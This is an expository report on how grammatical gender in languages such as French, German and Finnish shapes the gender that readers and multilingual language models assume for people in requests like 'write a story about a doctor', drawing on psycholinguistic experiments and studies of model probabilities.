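# How grammatical gender affects what multilingual AI models assume when a request leaves gender open

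## Grammatical gender and requests that leave gender open

Grammatical gender sorts a language's nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine, and articles, adjectives or verbs must agree with the noun's class. French, German, Hebrew and Russian have grammatical gender, but Finnish and Turkish do not. People who use AI models often mention a person whose gender they have no reason to state, as in "Write a short story about a doctor". In English, that request leaves the doctor's gender open. A German or French user has to choose a masculine or feminine form, or word the request to avoid the choice, and convention favours the masculine. The model then has to choose which forms to use in its answer.

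A sentence like this is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves open something the answer may have to settle, in this case a person's gender. It also leaves open the doctor's age and home town, but German and French articles don't vary with those, so the answer can leave them open too.

### The class of a noun and the gender of a person

*A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition of grammatical gender with three conditions: all nouns belong to classes, other words agree with them, and the classes correlate considerably with sex. The third condition causes most of the confusion because the correlation is loose. It hardly exists for nouns that refer to things. The word for "table", for example, is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*). The correlation is much stronger for nouns that refer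 to people. A French speaker usually calls a male teacher *l'enseignant* and a female one *l'enseignante*.

Some nouns for people are exceptions because their grammatical gender doesn't change with referential gender, the gender of the person a word refers to. German *die Person* is feminine and *der Mensch* ("human being") is masculine, yet either can refer to anyone. French *une sentinelle* ("a sentry") stays feminine when the sentry is a man, so the feminine adjective ending in *la sentinelle est fatiguée* ("the sentry is tired") doesn't indicate the sentry's gender. The Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's language office, lists more than thirty such nouns in its *Appellations de personnes à genre grammatical fixe*, including *une victime*, *une recrue* and *un individu*. It distinguishes them from nouns like *médecin* ("doctor"), which are spelled the same for men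 and women but take an article that matches the person's gender: *un médecin*, *une médecin*. *Troubles dans l'épicène* (2026) points out that French speakers use the word *épicène* for both kinds, so French advice about "epicene" nouns could mean either kind.

A noun's grammatical gender sometimes differs from the gender of the person it refers to, and a later pronoun may match either one. In a chapter of *The Expression of Gender*, edited by Corbett (2014), Sally McConnell-Ginet gives the example of a French speaker who calls the philosopher Julia Kristeva *le professeur* (masculine) and then very probably refers to her as *elle* ("she"). German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter, and speakers follow it with either *es* ("it") or *sie* ("she"). The farther the pronoun is from the noun, the more often speakers match it to the person instead.

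Besides grammatical gender, Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, distinguish lexical gender and social gender. Lexical gender is part of the meaning of a word such as "mother", whether or not the word refers to an actual person. Social gender includes the expectations people attach to roles. Many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" assume the cousin is a woman, though no word in the sentence marks gender. A model can likewise assume a doctor's gender without grammatical cues, so it is hard to tell how much of an assumption comes from the language and how much from the profession.

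### Where languages mark a person's gender

Languages can be divided into three groups by how they show a person's gender. In French and German, most nouns for people have masculine and feminine versions, or at least take masculine and feminine articles. In English and Swedish, most nouns for people are the same for everyone, and gender appears mainly in pronouns such as "he" and "she". In Finnish and Turkish, neither nouns nor pronouns normally show gender. Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o* each cover both "he" and "she".

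*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rough three-way division to build test prompts for image generators. Gygax and colleagues use five groups, partly to accommodate languages like Norwegian and Dutch, whose nouns have classes but whose words for "teacher" or "neighbour" mostly do not have separate masculine and feminine forms. Friedrich and colleagues place Chinese in the group without gender, although written Chinese has different characters for "he" and "she".

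The division does not limit what speakers can express. A Turkish writer can add *kız* ("girl") or *erkek* ("man"), and Finnish has an old feminine *näyttelijätär* ("actress") beside the general *näyttelijä*. The linguist Jakobson made the general point in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". Underspecified requests cause trouble when the language of the answer requires a gender that the request leaves open.

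### One request in four languages

The table shows the doctor request in its most conventional wording. The German and French words for "story" are also feminine (*eine Kurzgeschichte*, *une courte histoire*), but their grammatical gender doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

| Language | Request | Gender marking for the doctor in the request | Where an answer marks it | What the request leaves open |
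|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Write a short story about a doctor. | None | "He", "she", "his", "her" | The doctor's gender |
| German | Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über einen Arzt. | *einen*, *Arzt* (masculine) | Article, noun, pronoun, possessive, adjectives before the noun | Whether the masculine means a man |
| French | Écris une courte histoire sur un médecin. | *un* (masculine) | Article, pronoun, adjectives, many participles | Whether the masculine means a man |
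| Finnish | Kirjoita lyhyt tarina lääkäristä. | None | Nowhere, unless the writer adds it | The doctor's gender |

Suppose the story opens with a tired doctor putting on a coat. In English, the writer can begin "The doctor was tired and put on" without indicating gender, and can avoid choosing between "his coat" and "her coat" by writing "a coat" or "their coat". In German, the writer has to choose at the first word: *Der Arzt war müde und zog seinen Mantel an* for the masculine, or *Die Ärztin war müde und zog ihren Mantel an* for the feminine. The article, noun and possessive all change, but the adjective *müde* does not.

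French marks gender on different words. The masculine version is *Le médecin était fatigué et a mis son manteau*, and the feminine is *La médecin était fatiguée et a mis son manteau*. The adjective changes but the possessive does not, because *son* agrees with the coat. The Finnish sentence, *Lääkäri oli väsynyt ja puki takin ylleen*, has only one version. A Finnish story can leave the doctor's gender open to the end, using *hän* throughout, unless the writer gives the doctor a name or mentions that the doctor is somebody's mother.

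Gygax and colleagues list the French noun *médecin* among words that lack a feminine counterpart, but the OQLF gives *une médecin* as ordinary usage. Its *Formation du féminin des appellations de personnes* advises against *femme médecin* on the ground that nobody writes *homme médecin*. A French writer who agrees with Gygax and colleagues may well write *le médecin* about a woman.

The masculine in the German and French requests is ambiguous. A user who writes *über einen Arzt* may want a story about a man, or may be using the generic masculine, a masculine form used for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. The feminine has no such generic use, so a user who writes *über eine Ärztin* has specified a woman.

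One of two common ways to avoid choosing a gender is to use an inclusive form, wording meant to cover all genders. A German user can pair the nouns (*über eine Ärztin oder einen Arzt*) or combine them with the gender star (*über eine\*n Ärzt\*in*), a spelling that the Council for German Orthography had not accepted by mid-2021. People who use the star intend it to include those who are neither men nor women, but whether it does is debated.

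The other is a neutral paraphrase that avoids the gendered noun, such as "a person who treats patients", which in German could be *eine Person, die Kranke behandelt*. The text still has grammatical gender because *Person* is feminine, so the next sentence may well begin with *sie*, the pronoun a writer would also use for a woman.

### The user and the assistant

The doctor is one of three people whose gender may be open in such an exchange. The others are the user and the AI assistant, if the assistant counts grammatically as a person. English speakers rarely notice these two because "I" and "you" have no gender and English adjectives do not change form to match gender.

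In French, many adjectives that describe the speaker show gender. McConnell-Ginet contrasts *je suis heureux* with *je suis heureuse*, both "I'm happy", where the speaker chooses the masculine or feminine form. Adjectives that describe the person addressed work the same way. A model that ends its story with "I'm delighted to help, and if you are ready we can write the next chapter" has to choose in French between *ravi* and *ravie* for itself and between *prêt* and *prête* for the user. The model may have no information about the user's gender, and it has no sex for the adjective to match. It can still rephrase, for instance by using *avec plaisir* ("with pleasure") instead of *ravi* or *ravie*.

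Italian speakers face the same choice between *contento* and *contenta*, an example from *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translated text. Under these guidelines, annotators label English "I" and "you" as ambiguous unless the context makes the gender clear.

The three groups of languages do not predict these cases well. German has gendered nouns, but speakers mostly don't have to mark their own gender, since *ich bin glücklich* ("I am happy") is the same for everyone. In Russian, past-tense verbs agree with the subject's gender, so an assistant reporting "I wrote the story" must choose between masculine *napisal* and feminine *napisala*. Hebrew marks gender on singular commands, so a user who types "write" chooses between masculine *ktov* and feminine *kitvi*, and thereby assigns the assistant a grammatical gender.

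### Form and reading

This report distinguishes form from reading. The form is the gendered or neutral wording in a prompt or an answer. The reading is the gender a person or model takes the referent to have, shown by a later pronoun, name or picture. For a model, "reading" is shorthand for how it goes on to treat the character, and implies nothing about a mental image. If the German story begins with *Der Arzt*, the form is masculine, but this alone does not show that the model assumed a man.

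The German dictionary Duden changed its definition of the masculine noun *Arzt* ("doctor") although the word's grammar had stayed the same. Wolf (2021), in *Der Duden, die Genera und die Geschlechter*, compares the entries. The 2015 and 2019 editions defined the word as *jemand* ("someone") with medical training and a licence to practise, but by 2021 the online edition had *männliche Person* ("male person") instead. Wolf objects that maleness is not part of the word's general meaning and that context should supply it where necessary. If lexicographers disagree about what *Arzt* means on its own, the word alone in a model's answer does not show which gender the model assumed.

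A model that writes *der Arzt* may have assumed that the doctor is a man, but it may also be following the convention of the generic masculine or repeating the noun the user typed. Later details are better evidence. If the doctor is called Thomas or is somebody's father, it is fairly clear that the character is a man. In English, "he" is also informative because "doctor" does not determine the pronoun. In German, *er* adds little because it agrees with *Arzt* whatever the doctor's gender, but *sie* after *der Arzt* would be strong evidence that the character is a woman.

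The masculine becomes harder to explain as generic as a story goes on. Cao and Daumé hold that referential gender exists only where there is someone to refer to, and a request for "a story about a doctor" does not yet refer to a particular doctor. The answer creates one, and after three pages of *der Arzt* and *er* about that character, it is hard to maintain that the gender is unknown or irrelevant. The form also matters to readers, whatever the model assumed, because they often take even a masculine meant generically to refer to men.

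A model's default reading is the one it produces most often when the request leaves gender open. Finding it requires sending the same request many times, because a single story shows only one reading. If 80 of 100 English stories have a male doctor, the default reading is a man. Grammatical gender in the prompt cannot be the reason, because the English request contains none.

### Translation can add or remove gender

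Comparing a model's behaviour in two languages requires translating the request, and the translation may not carry the same information. Jakobson gives the example "I hired a worker". A Russian translator must know whether the worker was a man (*rabotnik*) or a woman (*rabotnitsa*), a question that an English speaker might find irrelevant or indiscreet. The Russian sentence does not distinguish "a worker" from "the worker", a distinction that English requires. Repeated translation back and forth can therefore strip a sentence of its original content, although more context reduces the loss.

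Translating from Finnish or Turkish into English raises the same problem with pronouns. *Translate With Care* (2025) notes that the translator must make a decision about gender, which the source may not specify. For example, the Finnish pronoun in "*Hän* is a doctor" has to become "he", "she" or "they".

Translating through English can also remove information about gender. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) gives the example of translating "I felt alienated" from Italian into French. Both languages can mark the speaker's gender on the participle, so a faithful translation should keep it. English doesn't mark it there, so anyone who translates through English has to guess the gender when writing the French.

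Translating the doctor request can add or remove information about gender. Translating "a doctor" as *eine Ärztin* specifies that the doctor is a woman. Translating *eine Ärztin* back as "a doctor" loses that information, while "a female doctor" keeps it but adds an emphasis the German lacked. Translating "a doctor" as *einen Arzt* adds a masculine form, but may or may not specify that the doctor is a man. Friedrich and colleagues therefore match the English "doctor" with several German versions (*Doktorin*, *Doktor* read as male, *Doktor* read generically, *Doktor\*in*) and conclude that no simple one-to-one translation exists.

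This matters for cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model behaves the same way when the same request is made in different languages. If a model produces more male doctors when asked for *einen Arzt* in German than when asked about *lääkäristä* in Finnish, the difference could come from the masculine form, which only the German request contains, or from what the model has learned about doctors from German and Finnish texts.

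## How people read the generic masculine

Psychologists were trying to separate the effect of a masculine noun from the effect of beliefs about a profession before anyone looked for either effect in language models. Some compared languages with and without gendered nouns, and others changed only the wording within one language.

### Spies, neighbours and beauticians

In 2008, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues gave English, French and German speakers the same reading test (*Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*). Each item had two sentences. The first introduced a group, as in "The spies came out of the meeting room". The second mentioned men or women in it, as in "It was obvious that one of the women was really angry". Participants decided whether the second sentence could continue the first. Someone who takes the spies to be a mixed group should accept a continuation about women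 as readily as one about men.

The researchers chose 36 role nouns for which other people had already estimated the percentage of men. The table gives the average estimates.

| Stereotype | Examples | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male (12 nouns) | Spies, surgeons, engineers | 68% men | 74% men | 72% men |
| Neutral (12 nouns) | Neighbours, musicians, skiers | 52% men | 49% men | 52% men |
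| Female (12 nouns) | Beauticians, nurses, dancers | 35% men | 24% men | 30% men |

The French and German nouns were all masculine plurals. The English nouns don't mark gender, so the English version served as the control.

English speakers followed the stereotypes, according to a later summary of the results in *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009). They accepted continuations about men more often after "spies" and about women more often after "beauticians", and accepted both equally often when the role was neutral. French and German speakers accepted continuations about men more often for all three groups of nouns, by a margin that did not depend on the stereotype. This was true even for nouns like *Kosmetiker* ("beauticians"), an occupation in which German respondents had put the share of men at 11%. Readers of the masculine form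 also took 242 milliseconds longer on average to accept a continuation about women than one about men. The delay also appeared with female-stereotyped groups such as dressmakers, according to the British Psychological Society.

Weak stereotypes can't explain the German result, since the German estimates were further from 50% than the English ones. But the three language groups differed in more than grammar, so comparing them can't rule out other causes. Norwegian now mostly uses the old masculine role nouns for everyone. In a Norwegian version of the test, students followed the stereotype when a role had one, but leaned male when it had none. The researchers, Gabriel and Gygax, called this male lean an "aftertaste" of the old gender marking. It could also be a general habit of assuming men, which would need no grammatical explanation.

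### Four French wordings

Tibblin and colleagues got around the problem of comparing languages by changing only the wording within French. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, later adapted the sentence pairs from this 2023 experiment to language models. The 153 participants were native French speakers who read about 22 groups without a strong stereotype, such as neighbours and tennis players. Each participant saw only one type of wording:

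- the masculine, *les voisins* ("the neighbours")
- the full pair, *les voisines et voisins*
- the contracted pair, *les voisin·es*
- a neutral paraphrase, such as *le voisinage* ("the neighbourhood") or *les locataires* ("the tenants").

The second sentence again mentioned men or women. The odds ratios in the published analysis imply the following acceptance rates for a typical participant and noun.

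| Wording | Accepts men | Accepts women |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 96% | 78% |
| Full pair | 97% | 98% |
| Contracted pair | 89% | 97% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 96% | 91% |

In the raw data, participants accepted that a masculine phrase such as *les voisins* could include women in 301 of 423 cases (71%), less often than they accepted men. They were also about 12% slower to accept women than men, a small effect by the usual convention (Cohen's *d* of 0.26). Participants took 2.1 seconds on average to reject the women and 2.5 to accept them. The researchers' explanation is that many of those who accepted had first assumed a group of men and then revised that assumption.

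Full pairs removed the lean, and neutral paraphrases reduced it. The contracted pair, as in *voisin·es*, produced a slight lean towards women. The researchers suggest two explanations. The dot sets off the feminine ending, so some readers may remember the word as the feminine *voisines*. Or readers may associate the dot with feminism and therefore think of women.

German researchers have found a similar bias with the gender star. In a 2022 experiment by Körner and colleagues, forms like *Student\*innen* favoured women, though less strongly than the masculine favoured men. Speakers often pronounce the star as a short pause, or glottal stop, before *-innen*. In *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German*, participants made fewer errors on sentences about women than on sentences about men after hearing this pause, and the masculine had the opposite effect. Both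 biases were smaller than the one after a feminine noun meant for everyone. But in *Neutral is not fair enough*, a similar French study, readers responded about equally fast to men and women after contracted pairs.

In *There are more women in joggeur·euses than in joggeurs* (Tibblin, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023), 1,018 French speakers estimated the percentage of women in 22 groups without a strong gender stereotype. They gave lower estimates when they saw the masculine form than when they saw inclusive or neutral wording.

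Inclusive forms seem to raise people's estimates of the share of women in a profession, but higher estimates are not always more accurate. The École normale supérieure in Paris describes work in which Hualin Xiao and colleagues compared such estimates with the gender ratios of professions. For professions with a balanced ratio, people underestimated the share of women after the masculine and were accurate after inclusive forms. For male-stereotyped professions, the masculine led to accurate estimates and inclusive forms led to overestimates. For female-stereotyped professions, people's estimates were too low whatever the wording, by about 20 percentage points after the masculine and 12 after the contracted form.

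### Naming people

Sentence tests mention men or women, which may draw attention to gender. Naming tasks avoid this, and they resemble what a model does when it invents a character. *In German all professors are male* (2022) lists several naming studies. In a 2000 study by Heise, participants gave the people in a story male names more often when the story used generic masculines. In 2001, Stahlberg and colleagues asked Germans to name their favourite painters, athletes and musicians, and participants named more men when the question used the masculine.

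Harris Interactive, a polling company, put similar questions to French respondents in 2017. It asked them to name two famous writers, using one of three wordings: *deux écrivains* (masculine), *deux écrivains ou écrivaines* (masculine and feminine), or *deux personnes* famous for their writing. Respondents named twice as many women when the wording was inclusive. The pattern was less clear for television news presenters.

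| Wording | Only men | Only women | One of each | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 46% | 35% | 6% | 13% |
| Pair | 46% | 29% | 13% | 12% |
| "Two people presenting the news" | 36% | 32% | 19% | 13% |

Among respondents, 41% named at least one woman when asked with the masculine, 42% with the pair and 51% with the neutral paraphrase. Adding the feminine noun mainly shifted answers from two women to one woman and one man. More than a third of respondents named only women in answer to the masculine question, evidently because French viewers had well-known female presenters in mind.

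Naming tasks may therefore mostly measure who is famous. Keith, Hartwig and Richter (2022) also pointed out in *Ladies First or Ladies Last* that the samples were often small and selective. *Effects of the generic masculine and its alternatives* (2024) replicated the celebrity questions and addressed the first problem by asking participants what share of women they expected in each category. The effect of wording remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations and for participants' sex. Political orientation and a preference for inclusive language made no large difference.

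In another German study, participants listed politicians after reading either *Politiker* or *Politiker\*innen*. Those who read the form with the star listed more women but very few nonbinary people. Most participants were women, and they listed more politicians who weren't men than the male participants did. This suggests that the star makes readers think of women more than of the nonbinary people its users also mean to include.

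### Reminding readers of the rule

People seem to read the masculine as male even when they know and remember that it can refer to everyone. The oldest evidence for this concerns the English pronoun "he". In 1984, Hyde asked American children and college students to write a story about a character introduced with a generic "he" or "his", such as a kid excited about the first day of school. Gygax and colleagues report that 84% of the college students knew that "his" could cover both sexes, yet only 21% of their stories were about a female character. Among the schoolchildren's stories, 7% were. The task is close to asking a model for a story, but "he" is probably a harder case than *Arzt*, because English speakers otherwise meet few masculine forms that they must read generically.

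In a 2012 study by Gygax and colleagues, French speakers judged whether a relative, such as an aunt or an uncle, could belong to a group described by a masculine noun. Halfway through, the researchers reminded them to read the masculine as generic. Participants then accepted female relatives more often, but still took longer to accept them than male ones.

Rothermund and Strack (2024), in *Reminding May Not Be Enough*, tested a circumflex that marks a German masculine as generic. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, the circumflex did not correct readers' tendency to picture more men than women. The researchers concluded that knowing about the generic meaning is not enough to balance this tendency. Together with the 2012 result, this suggests that a reminder can change readers' considered answers without removing their first assumption.

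The surrounding words may affect how people read a masculine noun more than the rule that it can include women. In another French experiment, Gygax and Gabriel asked participants whether someone such as a mother could be one of a group of *infirmiers* (masculine, "nurses"). When the list contained only masculine nouns, participants tended to read them as referring to men. They became even less willing to include women in the masculine groups when the list also contained feminine nouns such as *infirmières*. The mixed list always came second, so practice may have contributed. Still, the result makes sense, because a writer who uses the feminine for women in one sentence gives readers a reason to think that the masculine in the next one means men.

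### Brain responses

People who press a yes or no button have had time to think, so their answers may reflect a late decision more than their first reading. Some researchers therefore record electrical activity at the scalp while participants read. A word that is hard to fit into a sentence often produces a positive voltage, called a P600, roughly 600 milliseconds after it appears.

In *Grammatical Gender in German Influences How Role-Nouns Are Interpreted* (2019), twenty participants read about a group such as *Studenten* (masculine, "students") or *Studentinnen* (feminine), followed by a mention of men or women. A brain response called the P600 appeared when women followed the masculine and when men followed the feminine. The researchers conclude that readers take the masculine to be male. But an earlier response, between 300 and 500 milliseconds, appeared only when men followed the feminine.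 Readers seem to have found women among *Studenten* less jarring than men among *Studentinnen*, as one would expect if the masculine favours men without excluding women. The small sample calls for some caution about this difference.

Glim, Körner and colleagues (2023), in *Early ERP indices of gender-biased processing elicited by generic masculine role nouns*, compared the German masculine with pairs that put the feminine first. Early brain responses favoured men after the masculine and women after the pair. In the French sentence test, by contrast, readers accepted men and women almost equally after full pairs. The results may differ because readers first respond to the feminine noun at the start of the pair and take in the masculine by the time they answer, though the difference in language could also be responsible.

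### How much of the lean comes from grammar

Nouns with a fixed grammatical gender, such as the masculine *un individu* and the feminine *une personne*, allow a more direct test of grammar's effect. If readers took *les voisins* for men only because the writer could have written *les voisines* but didn't, then *un individu*, which has no standard feminine form, should not bias readers toward men.

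Researchers in Grenoble tested this with 68 psychology students, 62 of them women. After masculine nouns of this kind, the students took 131 milliseconds longer to accept a continuation about a woman than one about a man. After feminine nouns the difference was 22 milliseconds, too small to be reliable. This suggests masculine grammar has an influence of its own, but the evidence is weakened by the inclusion of nouns like *nourrisson* ("infant"), which a speaker can follow only with the masculine pronoun *il*. Without such nouns, the bias toward men shrank and was no longer reliable.

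The absence of a female lean is harder to explain by grammar alone. The Grenoble researchers suggest that readers have a general tendency to assume men, which feminine grammar offsets and masculine grammar reinforces. There is some support for this in Finnish and Turkish, where readers also tend to take genderless pronouns to refer to men. If the suggestion is right, part of the male lean in French and German would not come from the masculine form.

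### Whether the masculine is neutral

Some linguists consider the generic masculine neutral, and the Académie française declared in 2002 that pairing masculine and feminine nouns was "useless". Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language* collects several objections to the experiments, including the philosopher Philipp Hübl's claim that most of these studies ignore stereotypes. That is a fair criticism of some, but Gygax and colleagues varied the stereotype systematically, and Tibblin and colleagues chose roles with almost no gender stereotype.

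Tomas Kubelik, an expert on German, objects that the questions make participants think about biological sex. This is a good objection to sentence tests and wordings that name both sexes, because a respondent who reads *écrivains ou écrivaines* may take it as a hint to include a woman. But it does not explain why French respondents named more female presenters when asked for "two people", a phrase that mentions neither sex.

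The linguist Franz Rainer argues that the male bias of the generic masculine is usually small and that context removes almost all of it. Laboratory sentences do lack context, and the 12% delay in French is small. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, also cites two null results, by Cole and colleagues and by Redl and colleagues. But wording can matter in longer texts too. In one experiment, 517 German speakers read a short text about expertise and then tried a riddle whose solution is that a specialist is a woman. Among those who read the text in inclusive language, 44% gave an answer with a female specialist, compared with 33% of those who read it with generic masculines.

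The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether the language allows the masculine to refer to everyone, and it does. *Neutral is not fair enough* gives the example of a French teacher who has thirty-four *étudiants*, only seven of whom are *étudiants*. The sentence is hard to process, but it makes sense if the first *étudiants* means students and the second means male students. The other question is how people read the masculine when nothing else indicates gender, which has to be tested by experiment. In French and German, readers include women less often and more slowly than men, by an amount that varies with the role and the test. The masculine is therefore not neutral in its effect on readers, even if a grammar describes it as neutral.

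Most of the German evidence concerns plural nouns, whereas a request for a story *über einen Arzt* concerns one person. In another study, German speakers filled in names for the people described. They were more open to including women when the masculine noun was plural, and when it was a noun like *Kindergärtner* ("kindergarten teacher"). They were less open to a mixed reading of nouns for male-stereotyped roles, such as *Programmierer* ("programmer"), especially in the singular. Readers may therefore lean more strongly towards a male reading for a single doctor than experiments with groups of neighbours or students suggest.

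## How language models interpret masculine and inclusive nouns

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The model learns the German word *Lehrer* ("teacher" or "teachers") from sentences in which people used it, without being given the rule that it can refer to teachers of any gender. In some of those sentences, the teachers were all men.

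### One form with two uses

Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, counted how often German press texts from 2006 to 2020 used masculine nouns generically and how often specifically for men. Two annotators read whole articles because a later sentence can show which use was meant. For example, two suspected terrorists could be a man and a woman, but a later mention that they are brothers shows that both are men. The annotators agreed on 6,195 uses of 21 nouns. The masculine form was generic in 99% of its uses for *Bürger* ("citizen"), 80% for *Lehrer* ("teacher") and 3% for *Präsident* ("president"). Every feminine form in the sample referred to women.

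A small calculation shows how this mixture can tilt a prediction. Suppose a text mentions some *Lehrer*, and the next sentence picks out either men or women among them. After a generic use, let the two be equally likely. After a male-specific use, only men are possible. If *g* is the generic share of the masculine uses, the probability that the next sentence mentions men is

*g* × ½ + (1 − *g*) × 1 = 1 − *g*/2

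With *g* = 0.8, that is 60%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would favour men by three to two, even though no writer in the example broke the rule or believed that most teachers are men.

The lean toward men arises because writers call all-female groups *Lehrerinnen*, so those groups never appear under the masculine form. English "teachers" covers all-female, all-male and mixed groups. In the press counts, *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* together occurred 576 times, of which 337 were generic, 85 referred specifically to men and 154 to women. If German had a single word for all of these, the same assumptions would put men in the next sentence only roughly 44% of the time.

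| Noun | Generic share of masculine uses | Men next, after the masculine form | Men next, if one form covered everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bürger* ("citizen") | 99% | 51% | 48% |
| *Lehrer* ("teacher") | 80% | 60% | 44% |
| *Künstler* ("artist") | 63% | 68% | 52% |
| *Präsident* ("president") | 3% | 99% | 85% |

The generic shares are the published figures, and the last two columns follow from the assumptions above. The difference between those two columns shows the effect of the masculine form. For *Präsident*, most of the lean toward men would exist even without the masculine form, because the press writes mostly about male presidents, and an English model would presumably learn that too.

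A real model also uses the context around the noun. If the article has already named the teachers as Hans and Volker, the names show that they are men and *g* becomes irrelevant. A request for a story *über einen Arzt* offers almost no context, so the mixture should matter more there than in a long article.

A singular noun probably strengthens the lean toward men. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found generic masculines mainly in the plural and in indefinite phrases. Their annotators were least certain about singular nouns with an indefinite article, such as *ein Chef* ("a boss"), the same construction as *einen Arzt*. If only half of such uses were generic, the formula would give 75% men. German speakers in the naming study were also less open to including women when the masculine noun was singular.

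### The company German nouns keep

If the two uses of *Lehrer* appeared in very different contexts, a model could learn to tell them apart. In *No genericity in sight*, Schmitz, Schneider and Esser (2023) compared the two uses using a learning algorithm much simpler than a language model. They took 830,000 sentences from German news sites. About 30,000 of the sentences contained role nouns such as *Anwalt* ("lawyer"), which four people labelled as generic or specific. For each word, the algorithm then computed a vector, a list of numbers recording how strongly the word is associated with the other words in its sentences.

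The researchers compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity of generic masculines to male-specific masculines was 0.996 in the singular and 0.991 in the plural, compared with 0.934 and 0.822 for feminine nouns. The masculine bias did not depend on how stereotypically male or female the role was.

The method itself made this ranking likely. The vector for a generic *Anwalt* was the sum of four parts: the base meaning, "singular", "masculine" and "generic". The male-specific *Anwalt* differed from it only in having "specific" in place of "generic", while *Anwältin* differed in two parts, "feminine" and "specific". Schmitz (2024), in *Instance vectors as a window to (non-)generic role noun semantics*, similarly objected that the vector for "generic" in the earlier work correlated strongly with the grammatical masculine, which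 could make every generic noun look too masculine.

Schmitz therefore dropped these components and represented each use of a noun by the average of the words around it, using windows of two, five and eight words. Generic masculines were still closer to male-specific masculines than to feminines. This is better evidence because the noun's own form is no longer part of the calculation, though the words around it may include articles and pronouns that agree with it. The result also suggests why a language model might have trouble separating the two uses. The model has no human labels, and the words around a generic *Anwalt* are much like those around a male-specific one.

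### Men, women or people

To test language models directly, Bartl and colleagues made 44 templates out of the sentence pairs they had adapted from the French experiment by Tibblin and colleagues. The first sentence of each template has a slot for a group, as in "The athletes were waiting on the steps". The second stops just before a word for people, as in "It was obvious that some of the". The researchers recorded how likely the model was to continue with "men", "women" or "people".

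For English they used 34 sets of three nouns, such as "sportsmen", "sportswomen" and "athletes". A second English version had singular nouns, followed by "he", "she" or "they". For German they used only plurals, because a singular article would already mark gender. They put ten nouns, including those for vets, referees and archaeologists, into eight forms each:

- the masculine, *Tierärzte* ("vets"), and the feminine, *Tierärztinnen*
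- the pair in both orders, *Tierärztinnen und Tierärzte* and *Tierärzte und Tierärztinnen*
- four contracted spellings, *TierärztInnen*, *Tierärzt:innen*, *Tierärzt\*innen* and *Tierärzt\_innen*.

The largest English model was Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). After plural nouns, it gave the highest probability to the word that matched the noun: "men" after "sportsmen", "women" after "sportswomen" and "people" after "athletes". However, "men" was about three times as probable as "women" after neutral nouns, and more probable than "people" after feminine nouns, even though "people" can describe a group of women.

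In the singular, Qwen2.5 gave "he" the highest probability even after neutral nouns. "She" came next, and "they" was only about 12% as likely as "he". That may reflect a general tendency to avoid "they" for one person as much as an assumption about athletes. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-2 further trained on text that used neutral nouns and singular "they". It ranked "they" first even after nouns like "sportswoman", but in the plural it still ranked "men" first after neutral nouns.

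The German model, LeoLM Mistral (7 billion parameters), gave *Männer* ("men") the highest probability after all eight forms, even feminine nouns like *Tierärztinnen* ("female veterinarians"). The probability of *Frauen* ("women") was highest after the feminine and second highest after the gender star. Every inclusive form raised the probability of both *Frauen* and the neutral *Personen* ("people"), but *Personen* generally remained less probable than *Frauen*, even after the spellings that writers use to include nonbinary people.

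The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in the plural results each factor accounted for.

| Factor | English (Qwen2.5) | German (LeoLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the group noun | 2% | 3% |
| Which of the three words follows | 3% | 33% |
| Combination of the two | 19% | 5% |

In English, a word's probability depended mostly on whether it matched the noun, but in German it depended mostly on the word itself, and *Männer* had a high probability whatever came before it.

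French readers behaved differently in the original experiment, where full pairs removed the male lean. But the measures aren't equivalent, because a reader can accept "women" as a good continuation and still be more likely to write "men". The model's probabilities are closer to measuring what someone would write.

### Free continuations

In another experiment, the models continued the second sentence on their own. Three annotators labelled 630 English continuations for the gender of anyone mentioned and whether that person could belong to the original group. In 396 continuations, someone could, and their gender matched the noun in the vast majority of cases. When a continuation introduced new people, some mismatches were unsurprising, because a sentence about husbands is likely to go on to mention wives.

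The German version was a pilot with 160 continuations, and one of the researchers labelled them all. In 100 of them the model referred back to the group. Masculine nouns mostly led to masculine continuations and occasionally to neutral ones, feminine nouns led to feminine ones, and inclusive forms generally led to neutral ones. The male bias was weaker than in the probability test.

Some of this agreement arose because the model often repeated the noun, and pairs in particular led to more pairs. Repeating a noun doesn't show how the model interpreted it, so these continuations are weak evidence about whom the model took the group to include.

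### Whether the bias is stronger in German

Bartl and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that masculine bias is much stronger in German than in English, because too much else changed along with the language.

The English and German tests used different models and nouns. LeoLM was the only German model, and Qwen2.5 has more than four times as many parameters. Model size may well matter, since the smallest of three English models from the OLMo family gave the masculine words the highest probabilities. The English sets included words for family members and monarchs, while the German list was mostly occupations, some of which the model may associate with men.

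The English example also uses "some of the men", which normally refers to men in the group already mentioned, while the German has *einige Männer* ("some men"), which can introduce new people. *Einige der Männer* would have been closer to the English. With *einige Männer*, a model could predict men after *Tierärztinnen* (female vets) without treating any of the vets as a man.

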